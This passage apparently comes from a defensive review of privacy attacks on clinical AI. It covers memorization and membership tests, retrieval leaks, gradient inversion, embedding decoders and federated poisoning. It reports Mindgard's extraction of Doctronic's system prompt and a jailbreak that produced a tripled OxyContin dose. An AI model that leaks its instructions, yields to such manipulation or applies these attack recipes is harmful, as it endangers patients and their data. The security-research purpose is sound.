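| T3 | Trains a classifier to predict diagnoses from embeddings | Embeddings | Near chance |
| T4 | Compares scores for members and non-members | Logits | No significant difference |
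| T5 | Changes the patient's age and repeats the prompt | Generated codes | Similar predictions at nearby ages |
| T6 | Tests people with rare diagnoses and people aged 85 or over | Depends on the test | Two rare diagnoses needed a closer look |

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe all six tests as black-box, but T3 needs embeddings, which means gray-box access, and T4 needs logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's text could not run either test. The other four need only generated output, but in large amounts. For T1, the researchers sampled hundreds of continuations per prompt.

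T2 produced the clearest signal. The researchers removed any code directly related to the sensitive condition, then flagged a patient if more than 30 percent of the generated continuations contained it. With the first 50 codes of each record, the results were:

| Diagnosis group | Share of patients who have it | Patients flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 23 | 0.411 | 0.018 |
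| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 0.577 | 0.084 |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 202 | 0.721 | 0.114 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the diagnosis, and recall is the share of patients with the diagnosis whom the test flags. For mental health diagnoses, about 146 of the 202 flags were correct, but the test missed almost nine in ten patients who had such a diagnosis. A flagged patient was 12 times as likely as the average patient to have one.

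These figures don't show how much the model memorized, because the researchers didn't report the same figures for patients outside the training data. Some flagged predictions were clearly sound medical inferences, such as predicting HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Others were less clear. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of continuations for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no clear sign of alcohol abuse in that prompt, but a doctor might wonder about it after repeated falls.

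T5 examines such cases by changing personal details and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If changing the age by a few years makes the prediction fall sharply, the model has probably tied the diagnosis to one person. If the prediction stays similar, it probably comes from a general pattern. The prediction stayed similar at nearby ages in the two cases shown in the main results, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse.

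The researchers checked this reasoning on a toy model built to "memorize" one sequence. The model produced the planted code every time for the original sequence, but only about 2.5 percent of the time after they changed the first digit. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the opposite interpretation of the test, but this experiment supports the one given here.) T5 can still miss memorization, because if an unusual combination of drugs is enough to trigger a memorized patient's record, changing the age may make no difference.

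The T3 result is less reassuring than it looks. With 50 codes, the classifiers reached an AUC of at most 0.57 from the embeddings, but the model's own generated codes reached 0.72 to 0.75 in T2. AUC, the usual measure here, is the chance that a test scores a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model therefore held information about these diagnoses that the classifiers missed, and a better classifier might extract more.

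In T6, the two worrying predictions followed rare codes for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Those codes almost give away the sensitive condition by themselves, so the predictions are weak evidence of memorization. In T2, the model flagged nobody aged 85 or over at any prompt length.

### What clinical language models have revealed

Early tests of models trained on clinical notes found little leakage. In 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from BERT, a model that fills in missing words, but their simple methods extracted nothing meaningful. Another team that year measured membership leakage of up to 7 percent in some clinical models. Smaller models and those of BERT's type tended to leak less. Today's chatbots use larger models that write continuous text, so the BERT results are poor evidence that chatbots are safe.

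The Yale model reproduced 3,192 identifiers in its 10,000 outputs, made up of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues had deliberately left identifiers in the training records. The count doesn't measure how many patients the model named, since a name could belong to the doctor who signed a report, as in the example they give. The attacker would also need the start of the patient's record, so this is close to a worst case.

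In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) asked what someone with less information could learn. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 family practices, then prompted it to write a note about a particular patient. To study the most harmful leaks, they used only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses.

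For each diagnosis, they compared four groups of 100 patients, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Two groups had the diagnosis and two did not, and one group in each pair came from the training data. The last column below shows how much better the model's notes revealed diagnoses for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for training patients | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
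|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, latest visit date, provider and practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

An appointment reminder contains most of the information in the bottom row, so a relative or a billing clerk could have it. With those details, 96 percent of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes, and these drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Adding part of the patient's latest note increased the copying but did not improve the average AUC.

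When the model's output indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98 percent of the time. But about half the test patients had had one, compared with 7.7 percent of the training patients. At the lower rate, the same performance would make these outputs right about 80 percent of the time. The results also count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which for HIV was about a third of outputs.

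Much of the copied text was harmless. About 36 percent of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have, and 45 percent of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. A test that counts only copied text would therefore exaggerate the harm. It could also miss a harmful leak, because a model can reveal a diagnosis in different words.

This is the strongest evidence here that a clinical language model can disclose a patient's diagnosis because it trained on that patient's notes. However, the evidence comes from one model, trained on notes with the identifiers left in. Ronaghi and colleagues also tested it before the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, and that training could make leaks more or less likely.

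A membership inference attack on another clinical model was much less successful. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Alexander Nemecek and colleagues tested Llemr, which answers questions about health records and was also trained on MIMIC-IV. They compared the model's loss on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with its loss on 10,000 pairs from outside it. The AUC was 0.539. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the attack identified 146 of the training pairs (1.46 percent), while random guessing would identify about 100.

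Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference (an AUC of 0.540), so an attacker would not need the exact text, but would need the probability of each token, which many chatbots don't show. The test used no reference models, so a likelihood-ratio test might find more leakage. Aroua and colleagues cite results ranging from near 0.5 for large general models to about 0.9 for small models after further training, so a hospital can't assume its own model will behave like Llemr.

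### Leaks from records the chatbot retrieves

A chatbot such as Duke's Scout adds the passages it retrieves to the prompt, so it can leak patient information without having memorized any. The search may fetch a record the user is not allowed to see, or the answer may include more of a permitted record than necessary.

In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reveal more patient detail than necessary. They inserted invented sensitive facts, such as homelessness or suicidal thoughts, into published case reports and wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. An automatic classifier then checked whether each answer revealed any of the invented facts.

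Without a privacy instruction, 70 to 98 percent of answers revealed patient data, depending on the model. Telling the models to protect privacy helped some much more than others. The rate fell from 89 to 61 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed at about 86 percent for Qwen 3.6. Adding a 100-word limit to the instruction cut GPT-5-nano's rate from 55 to 15 percent and lowered its usefulness score only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5.

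The exact rates are uncertain. In a sample of 350 answers, the classifier flagged leaks in 64 percent and human reviewers found them in 47 percent. The classifier flagged almost twice as many leaks as the reviewers for Qwen 3.6, but too few for GPT-5-nano, which wrote the longest answers.

Some of these disclosures may not be leaks, because whether a detail belongs in an answer depends on who is reading it. In one example, a patient lives in a car and has no refrigerator for injections that need one. The preferred answer mentions only "proper medication storage", but a nurse planning the patient's discharge needs to know about the car. The usefulness score may not capture this loss, because Guan and colleagues scored answers against reference answers that also left out the sensitive details.

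*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) comes closer to testing theft. Its experiments had models retrieve conversations between patients and doctors from the HealthCareMagic collection, and used prompts designed to make the models repeat them. Pythia-6.9B produced 264 verbatim repeats and Llama2-7B produced 235. A defence that changes how the model chooses its words reduced these to 127 and 168. That many repeats would still be unacceptable if the conversations belonged to other patients, so the system should never retrieve such records.

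### Hidden instructions and the Doctronic case

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* that in 2026 it obtained about sixty pages of internal instructions, or system prompt, from the medical chatbot Doctronic. The instructions covered the chatbot's tone, the order of a consultation, medical guidelines and the chatbot's knowledge cutoff date. Mindgard also found that Doctronic adds a summary of the user's earlier consultations to the instructions, so a system prompt can contain patient information as well as the developer's work.

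The testers also got the chatbot to give unsafe advice, including a tripled dose of the opioid OxyContin. The case drew attention because Utah was letting a Doctronic system renew some prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that Mindgard tested the company's public chatbot, not the Utah system. Mindgard did not access real patients' records or request any prescriptions.

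Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and tests its own systems against attacks. He said that a doctor reviews prescriptions outside the Utah programme, and that no Doctronic programme allows controlled drugs such as OxyContin. The company's leaders said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that Mindgard had found no new risks, because people can manipulate any chatbot of this kind into producing unsafe text.

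Pavelle also described how the Utah system differs. It takes medications from the patient's records, can only renew existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside databases. It covers 190 drugs, and the chatbot can't change the code that enforces these limits. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company could not "prove or disprove" that a separate version existed. The Utah design sounds much safer than relying on instructions, but the description comes from Pavelle's company, and Mindgard's test doesn't show whether the design works.

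Developers should assume that users will eventually see the system prompt. The model receives the prompt as text in the same stream as the user's messages and can output any part of it, even if the prompt includes an instruction to keep it secret. Garraghan told MedCity News that researchers can typically extract a chatbot's instructions just by talking to it. Others may get the instructions without going through the model, as the auditors of the anonymous patient chatbot did by reading its web traffic.

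A prompt should therefore contain nothing that would cause harm if a competitor or newspaper published it. It can include instructions on tone and formatting, and public medical guidelines, but not passwords, access keys, database addresses or other patients' details. It is harder to decide whether to include valuable clinical rules, but a developer can put some in ordinary code on the server and send the model only the result.

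To test whether a model reveals its hidden instructions, the system's owner can put a random string in the prompt and search every answer for it. The owner should also compare the answers with the real prompt, because the model may reword it. An outsider can't do either check, and the model may invent a convincing "system prompt". Text that appears in several separate conversations is more likely to be real.

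### Cleaning the training data

Removing names, dates and addresses before training (de-identification) takes away some of what an attacker wants and the details they would use to ask about a patient. In the experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, most of the leakage appeared only when the prompt included identifying details of a visit. A model trained on thoroughly de-identified notes would have no direct way to connect those details to the rest of the record, but the experiment didn't test this. EHRMamba2 and Llemr were trained on de-identified data and leaked little, but they differ from the family-practice model in too many other ways to show that de-identification was the reason.

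Automatic cleaning misses some sensitive information. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had overlooked, though 23 of them gave only the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance use, family relationships and unusual treatments. These are a bigger concern because such software isn't designed to remove them and together they could identify someone.

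*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) de-identified a large set of German discharge letters using fixed rules, several passes by a language model and manual checks. A hospital could do the same and record how many identifiers the manual check finds. The sample should include patients from minority groups, because Ronaghi and colleagues warn that de-identification works less well for some groups.

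To deal with repetition, a developer needs to remove duplicate passages as well as identical files, because the risky copies are passages that recur in different notes about the same patient. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5 percent appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. A developer can keep the earliest copy of each passage and delete the later ones, which preserves most of the medical content. But a model can also memorize a rare string that appears only once. Neither Li's nor Ronaghi's team measured how much removing duplicates would help, but a developer could use planted secrets to measure this on their own data.

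### Filtering answers and checking access

An output filter scans each answer before the user sees it. It can block phone numbers, record numbers or long passages that match the training data. This makes it useful as a last check, but it is less effective at detecting private information by its meaning. The privacy instructions in *MedPriv-Bench* had a similar weakness. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they reduced disclosure of identifying details, such as a patient's prominent position, from 36 to 6 percent, but disclosure of mental health facts only from 88 to 61 percent.

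A filter also can't block all patient information, because a clinician asking about a patient needs names, dates and diagnoses. A better rule is to block identifiers belonging to anyone other than the patient whose chart is open. A filter doesn't stop an attacker who has the model's files.

For retrieved records, the most important defence is to check access before the search. The server should identify the user from their login, look up which patients' charts they may open, and search only those. The language model should have no part in this decision, since a user may be able to prompt it to make an exception. Aroua and colleagues say that weak access controls and retrieving too many documents make theft easier. They also warn that a shared assistant can carry one patient's details into another's conversation, so the software should clear stored text whenever the user or patient changes.

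The same principle applies to actions. If a chatbot can renew a prescription, separate code should check the patient, drug and dose every time, whatever the conversation contains.

These checks are easy to test with two accounts and two invented patients. The tester puts a different random string in each patient's record, gives each account access to a different patient, and tries to obtain the other patient's string from each account. The attempts should include direct questions, reworded requests, and switching patients mid-conversation. The tester should inspect what the search returned as well as what the chatbot wrote. If the wrong record reached the model, the access check failed, even if the chatbot declined to discuss it.

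## Extraction through explanations, embeddings and federated training updates

Explanations, stored embeddings and federated training updates all give gray-box access, but to different people. Any user may see an explanation such as a heat map, but usually only an operator, an insider or an intruder can access stored embeddings and updates.

### How explanations give away parameters and patients

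Feature attributions are scores for how much each part of an input affected the answer. On an image, software shows them as a heat map. Many methods calculate them from the input gradient, which is the list of weights when the model's output is linear.

Extracting a logistic risk score takes one more step. The gradient of its probability p is p(1 − p) × w, so the attacker divides by p(1 − p) to recover the weights w. For the input (1, 0), the earlier two-feature score, with weights of 1 and 2 and an intercept of −2, returns a probability of 0.269 and a gradient of (0.197, 0.393). Dividing the gradient by 0.269 × 0.731 gives the weights, and the probability then gives the intercept. The attacker needs one query instead of the three required without gradients, and would still need only one for a score with 50 features, instead of 51.

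SHAP, another common method, can also reveal information about patients. In its simplest form, it gives each feature of a linear model the value w × (x − m), where w is the feature's weight, x is the patient's value and m is the feature's average in a reference dataset, often part of the training data. Suppose a yes-or-no HIV diagnosis gets −0.6 for "no" and 1.4 for "yes". The difference is the weight, 2, so m must be 0.3. The attacker now knows that 30 percent of the reference patients have HIV, which could expose individuals if the group is very small.

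A neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so a heat map describes the model only around the image it was made for. But a full gradient for a 224 by 224 grey image has 50,176 values, and an attacker can train a surrogate to match both these values and the model's answers. Most clinicians see much less detail. Grad-CAM, a popular type of heat map, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which in DenseNet121 is a 7 by 7 grid, so the smooth picture on the screen contains only 49 separate values.

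Heat maps can also help with membership inference because they may reveal the model's confidence. In a logistic model, the multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. A faint heat map therefore suggests a confident answer, and models tend to be more confident about their training records. A service that hides its scores could still reveal them through its explanations.

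Some tools explain a diagnosis by showing similar cases from the training data. An attacker who submits a patient's scan and gets the same scan back knows it was in the training data, without needing a statistical test. Other tools return counterfactuals, the nearest inputs that would get a different answer. For the risk score above, with a threshold of 0.5, the counterfactual for (0, 0) is (0.4, 0.8). The two features change in the ratio 1 to 2, which is the ratio of the weights. An attacker can work out the whole dividing line from that one answer, whereas finding it from labels alone would take about 20 queries.

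### Weighing the leak against the clinician's needs

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies. Researchers had used explanations to detect membership in the training data, train surrogate models, infer sensitive attributes and, in one study, reconstruct a complete training set. Some of the attacks worked on explanation methods that commercial services use. In *Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion* (Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz, 2025), adding Grad-CAM heat maps to a model's outputs significantly improved the images that an attack reconstructed.

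This evidence shows that the attacks are possible, but not how well they would work against a product with coarse heat maps and a query limit. The product's owner can measure this by training two surrogates, one with the heat maps and one without, and comparing how closely each agrees with the original model. The owner can test membership inference in the same way, by running the attack with and without the heat maps.

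Removing explanations can also make it harder to notice that a model has relied on the wrong thing, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray. Chang and colleagues cite an attack that planted a hidden trigger in a chest X-ray classifier, where explanations helped to identify the tampering. But Allana and colleagues report that users find feature attributions hard to understand and examples easy, so the explanations that clinicians find clearest may be the ones that disclose other patients' records.

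For an image classifier, a sensible compromise is to show coarse heat maps in the hospital's viewer and leave raw gradients out of the bulk interface. Scaling every map to the same range removes the clue that its magnitude gives about the model's confidence. Example cases shown as explanations should come from patients who agreed to that use. For a simple risk score, hiding the explanation achieves little if customers still see the probabilities.

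### Turning embeddings back into images, text or diagnoses

Suppose a program stores two laboratory values, x1 and x2, as e1 = x1 + x2 and e2 = x1 − x2. Anyone who knows the formulas can recover the first value as (e1 + e2)/2. If the program stored only e1, many patients would fit, and the attacker could only guess a typical one. Real embeddings fall between these cases, and the formulas are too complicated to reverse by hand. The attacker instead trains a decoder, a model that learns the reverse step from examples:

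1. They collect scans or notes similar to the hospital's.
2. They run these through the encoder, the part of the model that produces embeddings, and save each input with its embedding.
3. They train the decoder to produce the input from the embedding. For text, the decoder is a language model. To recover only a diagnosis, a simple classifier is enough.
4. They give the decoder the stolen embeddings.

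For the second step, the attacker needs the encoder's parameters or an interface that returns embeddings for chosen inputs. Knowing the architecture is not enough, because two encoders with the same design but separate training arrange their embeddings differently. The twelfth number in an embedding might vary with heart size for one encoder and with image brightness for the other. If a hospital uses a published encoder, the attacker can obtain the parameters from the published version. An attacker with the parameters can also adjust a candidate image until its embedding matches the stolen one.

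Knowing the architecture is more useful when the stolen numbers have a fixed meaning, as diagnostic scores do. Azhar and colleagues tested this on six public collections of medical images. They trained a target model and a shadow model, both with the ResNet-50 architecture, on separate halves of each collection. The attacker had a patient's scores from the target model but not its parameters.

The attacker first found images in their own collection with similar scores and averaged them. They then used the shadow model to adjust the average over 500 steps, and passed the result and the scores to a decoder. Azhar and colleagues compared the reconstructions with the originals using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The mean SSIM was 0.629 across the six collections and 0.697 for chest X-rays. Without the decoder, the overall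 mean was 0.505.

These figures probably overstate what the attacker learned about the patient. A list of diagnostic scores has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so most of the detail must have come from the attacker's own images of other people. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, starting from averaged similar images gave an SSIM of 0.695, compared with 0.248 from random noise. Since most chest X-rays look alike, a better test is whether the reconstruction is closer to the right patient than to others with the same diagnosis. The attacker also had data from the same source as the target's, and Azhar and colleagues expect worse results with data from another hospital.

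The experiment doesn't set an upper limit for embeddings, which usually contain many more numbers than the scores do. DenseNet121 produces 1,024 per image.

Rounding the scores to the nearest tenth or fifth did not significantly affect the reconstructions. The most effective defence, which reduced the mean SSIM to 0.236, was to mix each patient's scores with those of the 25 most similar patients, using random weights. But the patient's own scores then make up only about 4 percent of the mixture on average (1/26), which might be acceptable in a research dataset but not in a diagnosis.

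Stored embeddings should have the same access controls as the scans or notes they came from. If they aren't needed for search, the hospital can delete them, as Hokkaido University Hospital did. If it must keep them, it can train its own decoder and check whether the output identifies the right patient among similar patients.

### Recovering a patient's record from a training update

In federated learning, the server needs the hospitals' updates to train the shared model. If the model is a single linear layer and an update is computed from one patient's record, the server can recover that record exactly from the update.

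Each unit in the layer multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a bias, a constant like the intercept in a risk score. Let δ be how much the loss changes when the unit's output rises slightly. The gradient for the bias is δ, and the gradient for the weight on input x is δ × x. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient leaves x.

In this invented example, patient A is 70 and has HIV, and δ is 0.5. Patient B is 40 and doesn't have HIV, and δ is 0.25.

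| | Age ÷ 100 | Scaled blood test | HIV diagnosis | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A's record | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | – |
| Gradients from A alone | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After division | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | – |
| Patient B's record | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| Gradients from A and B added | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After division | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | – |

With two patients, the division returns a blend that matches neither. The attacker can tell it is a blend because an HIV value of 0.67 is impossible.

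Concern about such attacks has already affected one project. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the updates might expose sensitive information to the other participant, and the providers did not extend the project. The models used tabular patient data, the kind of input that the division can recover most directly.

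The first layer of a typical image network is not of this type, so the division doesn't return the image. Applied to the last layer, it can return the image's embedding, which the attacker could then give to a decoder.

### Gradient matching in deeper networks

For deeper networks, the attacker searches for an image that would have produced the same update. This is called gradient matching, or gradient inversion:

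1. The attacker starts with random noise or a typical scan.
2. They run it through the shared model and calculate the gradient it would produce.
3. They measure the distance between this gradient and the hospital's.
4. They adjust the image to reduce the distance, and repeat this thousands of times.

The attacker looks for the image x that minimises d(g(x), g*) + R(x), where g* is the hospital's gradient, g(x) is the gradient computed from x, d is the distance between them, and R is a penalty for images that look unnatural. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how an attacker can narrow the search by taking a generator trained on public images and searching only over the short list of numbers that controls it, instead of over every pixel.

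*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested gradient matching on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The researchers simulated a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the updates. Eight hospitals had 8 to 512 training images each and processed them in batches of four or eight. A ninth had a single image and sent an update after one training step.

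Only the ninth hospital leaked its training data. The reconstruction was close enough for the attacker to pick out the exact X-ray from all the hospitals' images. For the other hospitals, the attack produced realistic chest X-rays from later rounds of training, but none matched a real patient in the data. The attack started from an average X-ray, which already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the ninth hospital's image. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore counted a leak only if the reconstruction was more similar to the original than this starting image, and any such test should include the same check.

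In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) also recovered little when they attacked a model trained across four centres to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Even with one image slice per update, the attack recovered only the rough outline of the head, with an SSIM of 0.16.

### How training settings affect recovery

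Larger batches make recovery harder because each update mixes information from more patients. Valadi and colleagues partly reconstructed an everyday picture from a training update from Swin-T, a modern image classifier. When they added a second picture to the batch, the result was almost pure noise. With the other modern image classifiers they tested, they could not reconstruct even a single full-size picture.

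Running more local training steps before sending an update also makes reconstruction harder, because the server receives only the total change, not the gradient from each step. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that the quality of reconstructed images fell as the number of steps rose. But *NL-SME* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing images from updates that cover several steps, and an attacker can also combine evidence from many rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). Compressing the updates is not a reliable defence either. *Images in Motion?* (2025) notes that attackers have recovered data from heavily compressed gradients.

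Normalization can both hinder and help an attacker. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread in the current batch. This makes the gradient depend on the images in a more complicated way, which hinders matching. However, the network also keeps running averages of these statistics, and hospitals often send them with the update. A common rule is:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch average

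The server has the old and new averages, so it can calculate the batch average. If the old average is 2.0, the new one is 2.3 and the batch has a weight of 0.1 in the update, the batch average was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. This calculation is exact only for a single local training step. Valadi and colleagues used these exact values to improve their reconstructions. A hospital that trains with fixed averages instead loses the protection, and two of the models that had resisted reconstruction became vulnerable when trained this way.

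Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-tuned image models, but they exclude common medical set-ups, such as small networks, low-resolution images and certain older layer arrangements, which resemble the designs they found vulnerable. They also tested only one target image per setting and excluded attacks that use an image generator. Most of Valadi's team works for Scaleout Systems, and Hatamizadeh's team works for NVIDIA. Both companies develop federated-learning software.

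The hospital most at risk is a small one with a few patients with a rare disease. It can wait for more cases before sending an update, and the project can set a minimum number of patients and local training steps. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) proposes concentrating protection on the most exposed parts of medical images.

### Servers that alter the model

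A malicious server can change the model before sending it to hospitals so that their updates reveal more. Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* with a small language model and six simulated hospitals. The server inserted an extra linear layer near the start of the model.

The layer had 1,000 units, each of which switched on at a different threshold. Subtracting one unit's gradients from its neighbour's left only the contribution of tokens that fell between the two thresholds. If only one token did, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gave its embedding without the search that gradient matching needs, and the server then looked up the matching token.

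On hospital discharge documents, the attack recovered 65 to 70 percent of 32-token passages verbatim with a batch size of 64, and 27 to 29 percent with a batch size of 256. Some rounds with the larger batch leaked about as much as rounds with the smaller one. A report contains roughly 5 to 40 such passages, so a batch of 64 could come from only a few reports.

These rates are surprisingly high. Even the smaller batch contained 2,048 tokens for 1,000 units, so many tokens should have blended together. Repeated words, which have the same embedding, may explain part of the result, but the exact figures need an independent check. The experiment also used no defences.

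Hospitals can easily catch this particular change by comparing the model they receive with a published reference before training, because the extra layer added about 193,000 parameters to a model of 13.4 million. The comparison should cover the code and parameter values as well as the parameter count, because a server could also tamper with existing layers.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. This example covers one parameter and three hospitals:

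| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 (with B), +6 (with C) | 20 |
| B | 7 | −10 (with A), +3 (with C) | 0 |
| C | −2 | −6 (with A), −3 (with B) | −11 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 9. Real systems use much larger random numbers and need a way to remove the leftover masks if a hospital drops out.

Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation as a defence against membership inference. Without it, the server calculated the gradient that a patient's scans would produce and compared its direction with each centre's update. This attack achieved an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, a far more worrying result than the blurred reconstructions from the same project. However, the attacker already had the scans, and because the centres used different scanners, the attack may partly have recognised a centre's images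 rather than individual patients.

With secure aggregation, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56 at three centres and to 0.23 at the fourth. Raggio and colleagues call these levels near-random, but 0.23 is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An attacker who knew to reverse every guess would score 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients, so its result may be due to chance. The synthetic CT scans were about as accurate as they were without secure aggregation.

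The total can still reveal an individual hospital's update. If A and B work together, they can subtract their combined 11 from the total of 9 to get C's −2. With only two hospitals, as in the Swedish pilot, each can always find the other's update by subtracting its own. Records of which hospitals took part in each round can also expose an update. If C misses the next round and the others send similar updates, the total rises to about 11, and subtracting that from the earlier 9 gives approximately C's update. *Images in Motion?* warns that attackers could use such records to separate individual updates.

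Secure aggregation also does not protect against everything a malicious server can do. If only one token across all the hospitals falls between two thresholds, the server can still recover it by applying the division to the summed updates, although it won't know which hospital the token came from. The finished model can also leak what it has memorized. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* therefore recommends several layers of defence, including audits and methods that resist harmful updates.

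### Poisoning that makes a model memorize someone else's data

A participant can also make the shared model memorize another hospital's data without seeing that data, as Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. The attacker needs to know only the form in which a secret appears, such as "SSN number for Alice is" followed by nine digits.

The attacker fills in the form with random wrong numbers and trains their copy of the model to assign those numbers low probability. Meanwhile, the honest hospital's ordinary training makes the true number more likely. After the server averages the updates, the model assigns the true number a higher probability than similar numbers. The attacker then gives the finished model the start of the form and has it fill in the rest.

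In the federated experiments, one of ten participants was malicious and targeted 100 secrets held by the others. After poisoning, the language models gave the true answer a probability above 50 percent for 83 to 100 of the secrets, depending on the model, compared with at most seven without poisoning. In models that read both images and text, poisoning raised the extraction rate for medical forms from 1–9 percent to 86–100 percent. The poisoned models did about as well as before on standard tests, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack.

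The conditions favoured memorization. In the language experiments, each participant went through its data 10 times per round for 80 rounds, so an honest hospital could have trained on a secret 800 times. The attacker also had to know the exact wording around the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues say that a variant of the attack gets around differential privacy, but it ranked the secret first only when the noise was too weak to give any formal guarantee.

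Secure aggregation makes this attack harder to detect, because the server can't inspect the malicious update. The server could take the median of the updates instead of the average, which limits the influence of any one participant. Raggio and colleagues found that this worked well when a centre trained on pure noise, but inconsistently when the noise was slight. They didn't test it against poisoning that increases memorization. Taking the median also requires access to the individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

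Before using real patient data, a federation can test whether its model will leak training records. One hospital adds invented identifiers to its training records, and another tries to extract them from the finished model, knowing only their format. If the model completes the identifiers, the project needs fewer passes through the data, stricter checks on who can join, or a different training method.

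## Taking code and weights from apps, devices and servers, and protecting them

An attacker who copies a model's files gets white-box access without having to reconstruct the model from its answers to queries. How hard the files are to copy depends mostly on where the model runs. A phone app delivers them to every user, a medical device holds them inside a case that its owner can open, and a server keeps them behind logins.

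### Why a phone can't fully hide a model from its owner

To run a model, a phone has to load the parameters into memory as usable numbers. The phone's owner controls the storage and, with some skill, can read the memory too. A developer can make the stored files hard to understand, but the app has to turn them back into a working model by itself, so whatever it needs for that step is also on the phone.

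In a survey called *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that a model file contains the network's structure as well as its parameters, and often comes with labels. The rest of the app's package can be just as useful to a thief. This table describes an invented app that checks photographs of moles:

| Item in the package | Example | What the attacker gains |
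|---|---|---|
| Model file | Layers and parameters | White-box access |
| Preprocessing code | Resizes the photo and divides each brightness value by 255 | Inputs in the form the model expects |
| Thresholds | "See a doctor" at a score of 0.3 or more | The same decisions as the product |
| Keys | A password for the company's photo server | Possibly other patients' photos |

A stolen model may be useless without its preprocessing code. If the model expects brightness values between 0 and 1 and the thief supplies values up to 255, its answers will be meaningless. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that many of the models they extracted from apps lacked a description of their inputs and outputs, so they had to watch the apps running to fill in the missing details.

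An access key stored in an app can be more useful to an attacker than the model. Every copy of the app contains the same key, and if that key gives access to a database, it can expose patients who have never used the app. The developer should keep such keys on a server and have each user log in.

Phone versions of models usually can't calculate gradients, which attackers use to search for inputs that fool a model. This is a weak barrier, because REOM, a research system described by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, converts phone models back into a form that supports gradients.

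### What studies of phone apps have found

The main evidence on phone apps is several years old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one US store and two Chinese ones. They found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, of which 602 (41 percent) stored the models without encryption.

The researchers detected encryption by measuring each file's entropy, or how random its bytes looked. Entropy is 8 bits per byte if all 256 byte values are equally common, and 0 if one value fills the file. Encrypted files score very close to 8, so they set the cut-off at 7.99. In one of the Chinese stores, unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

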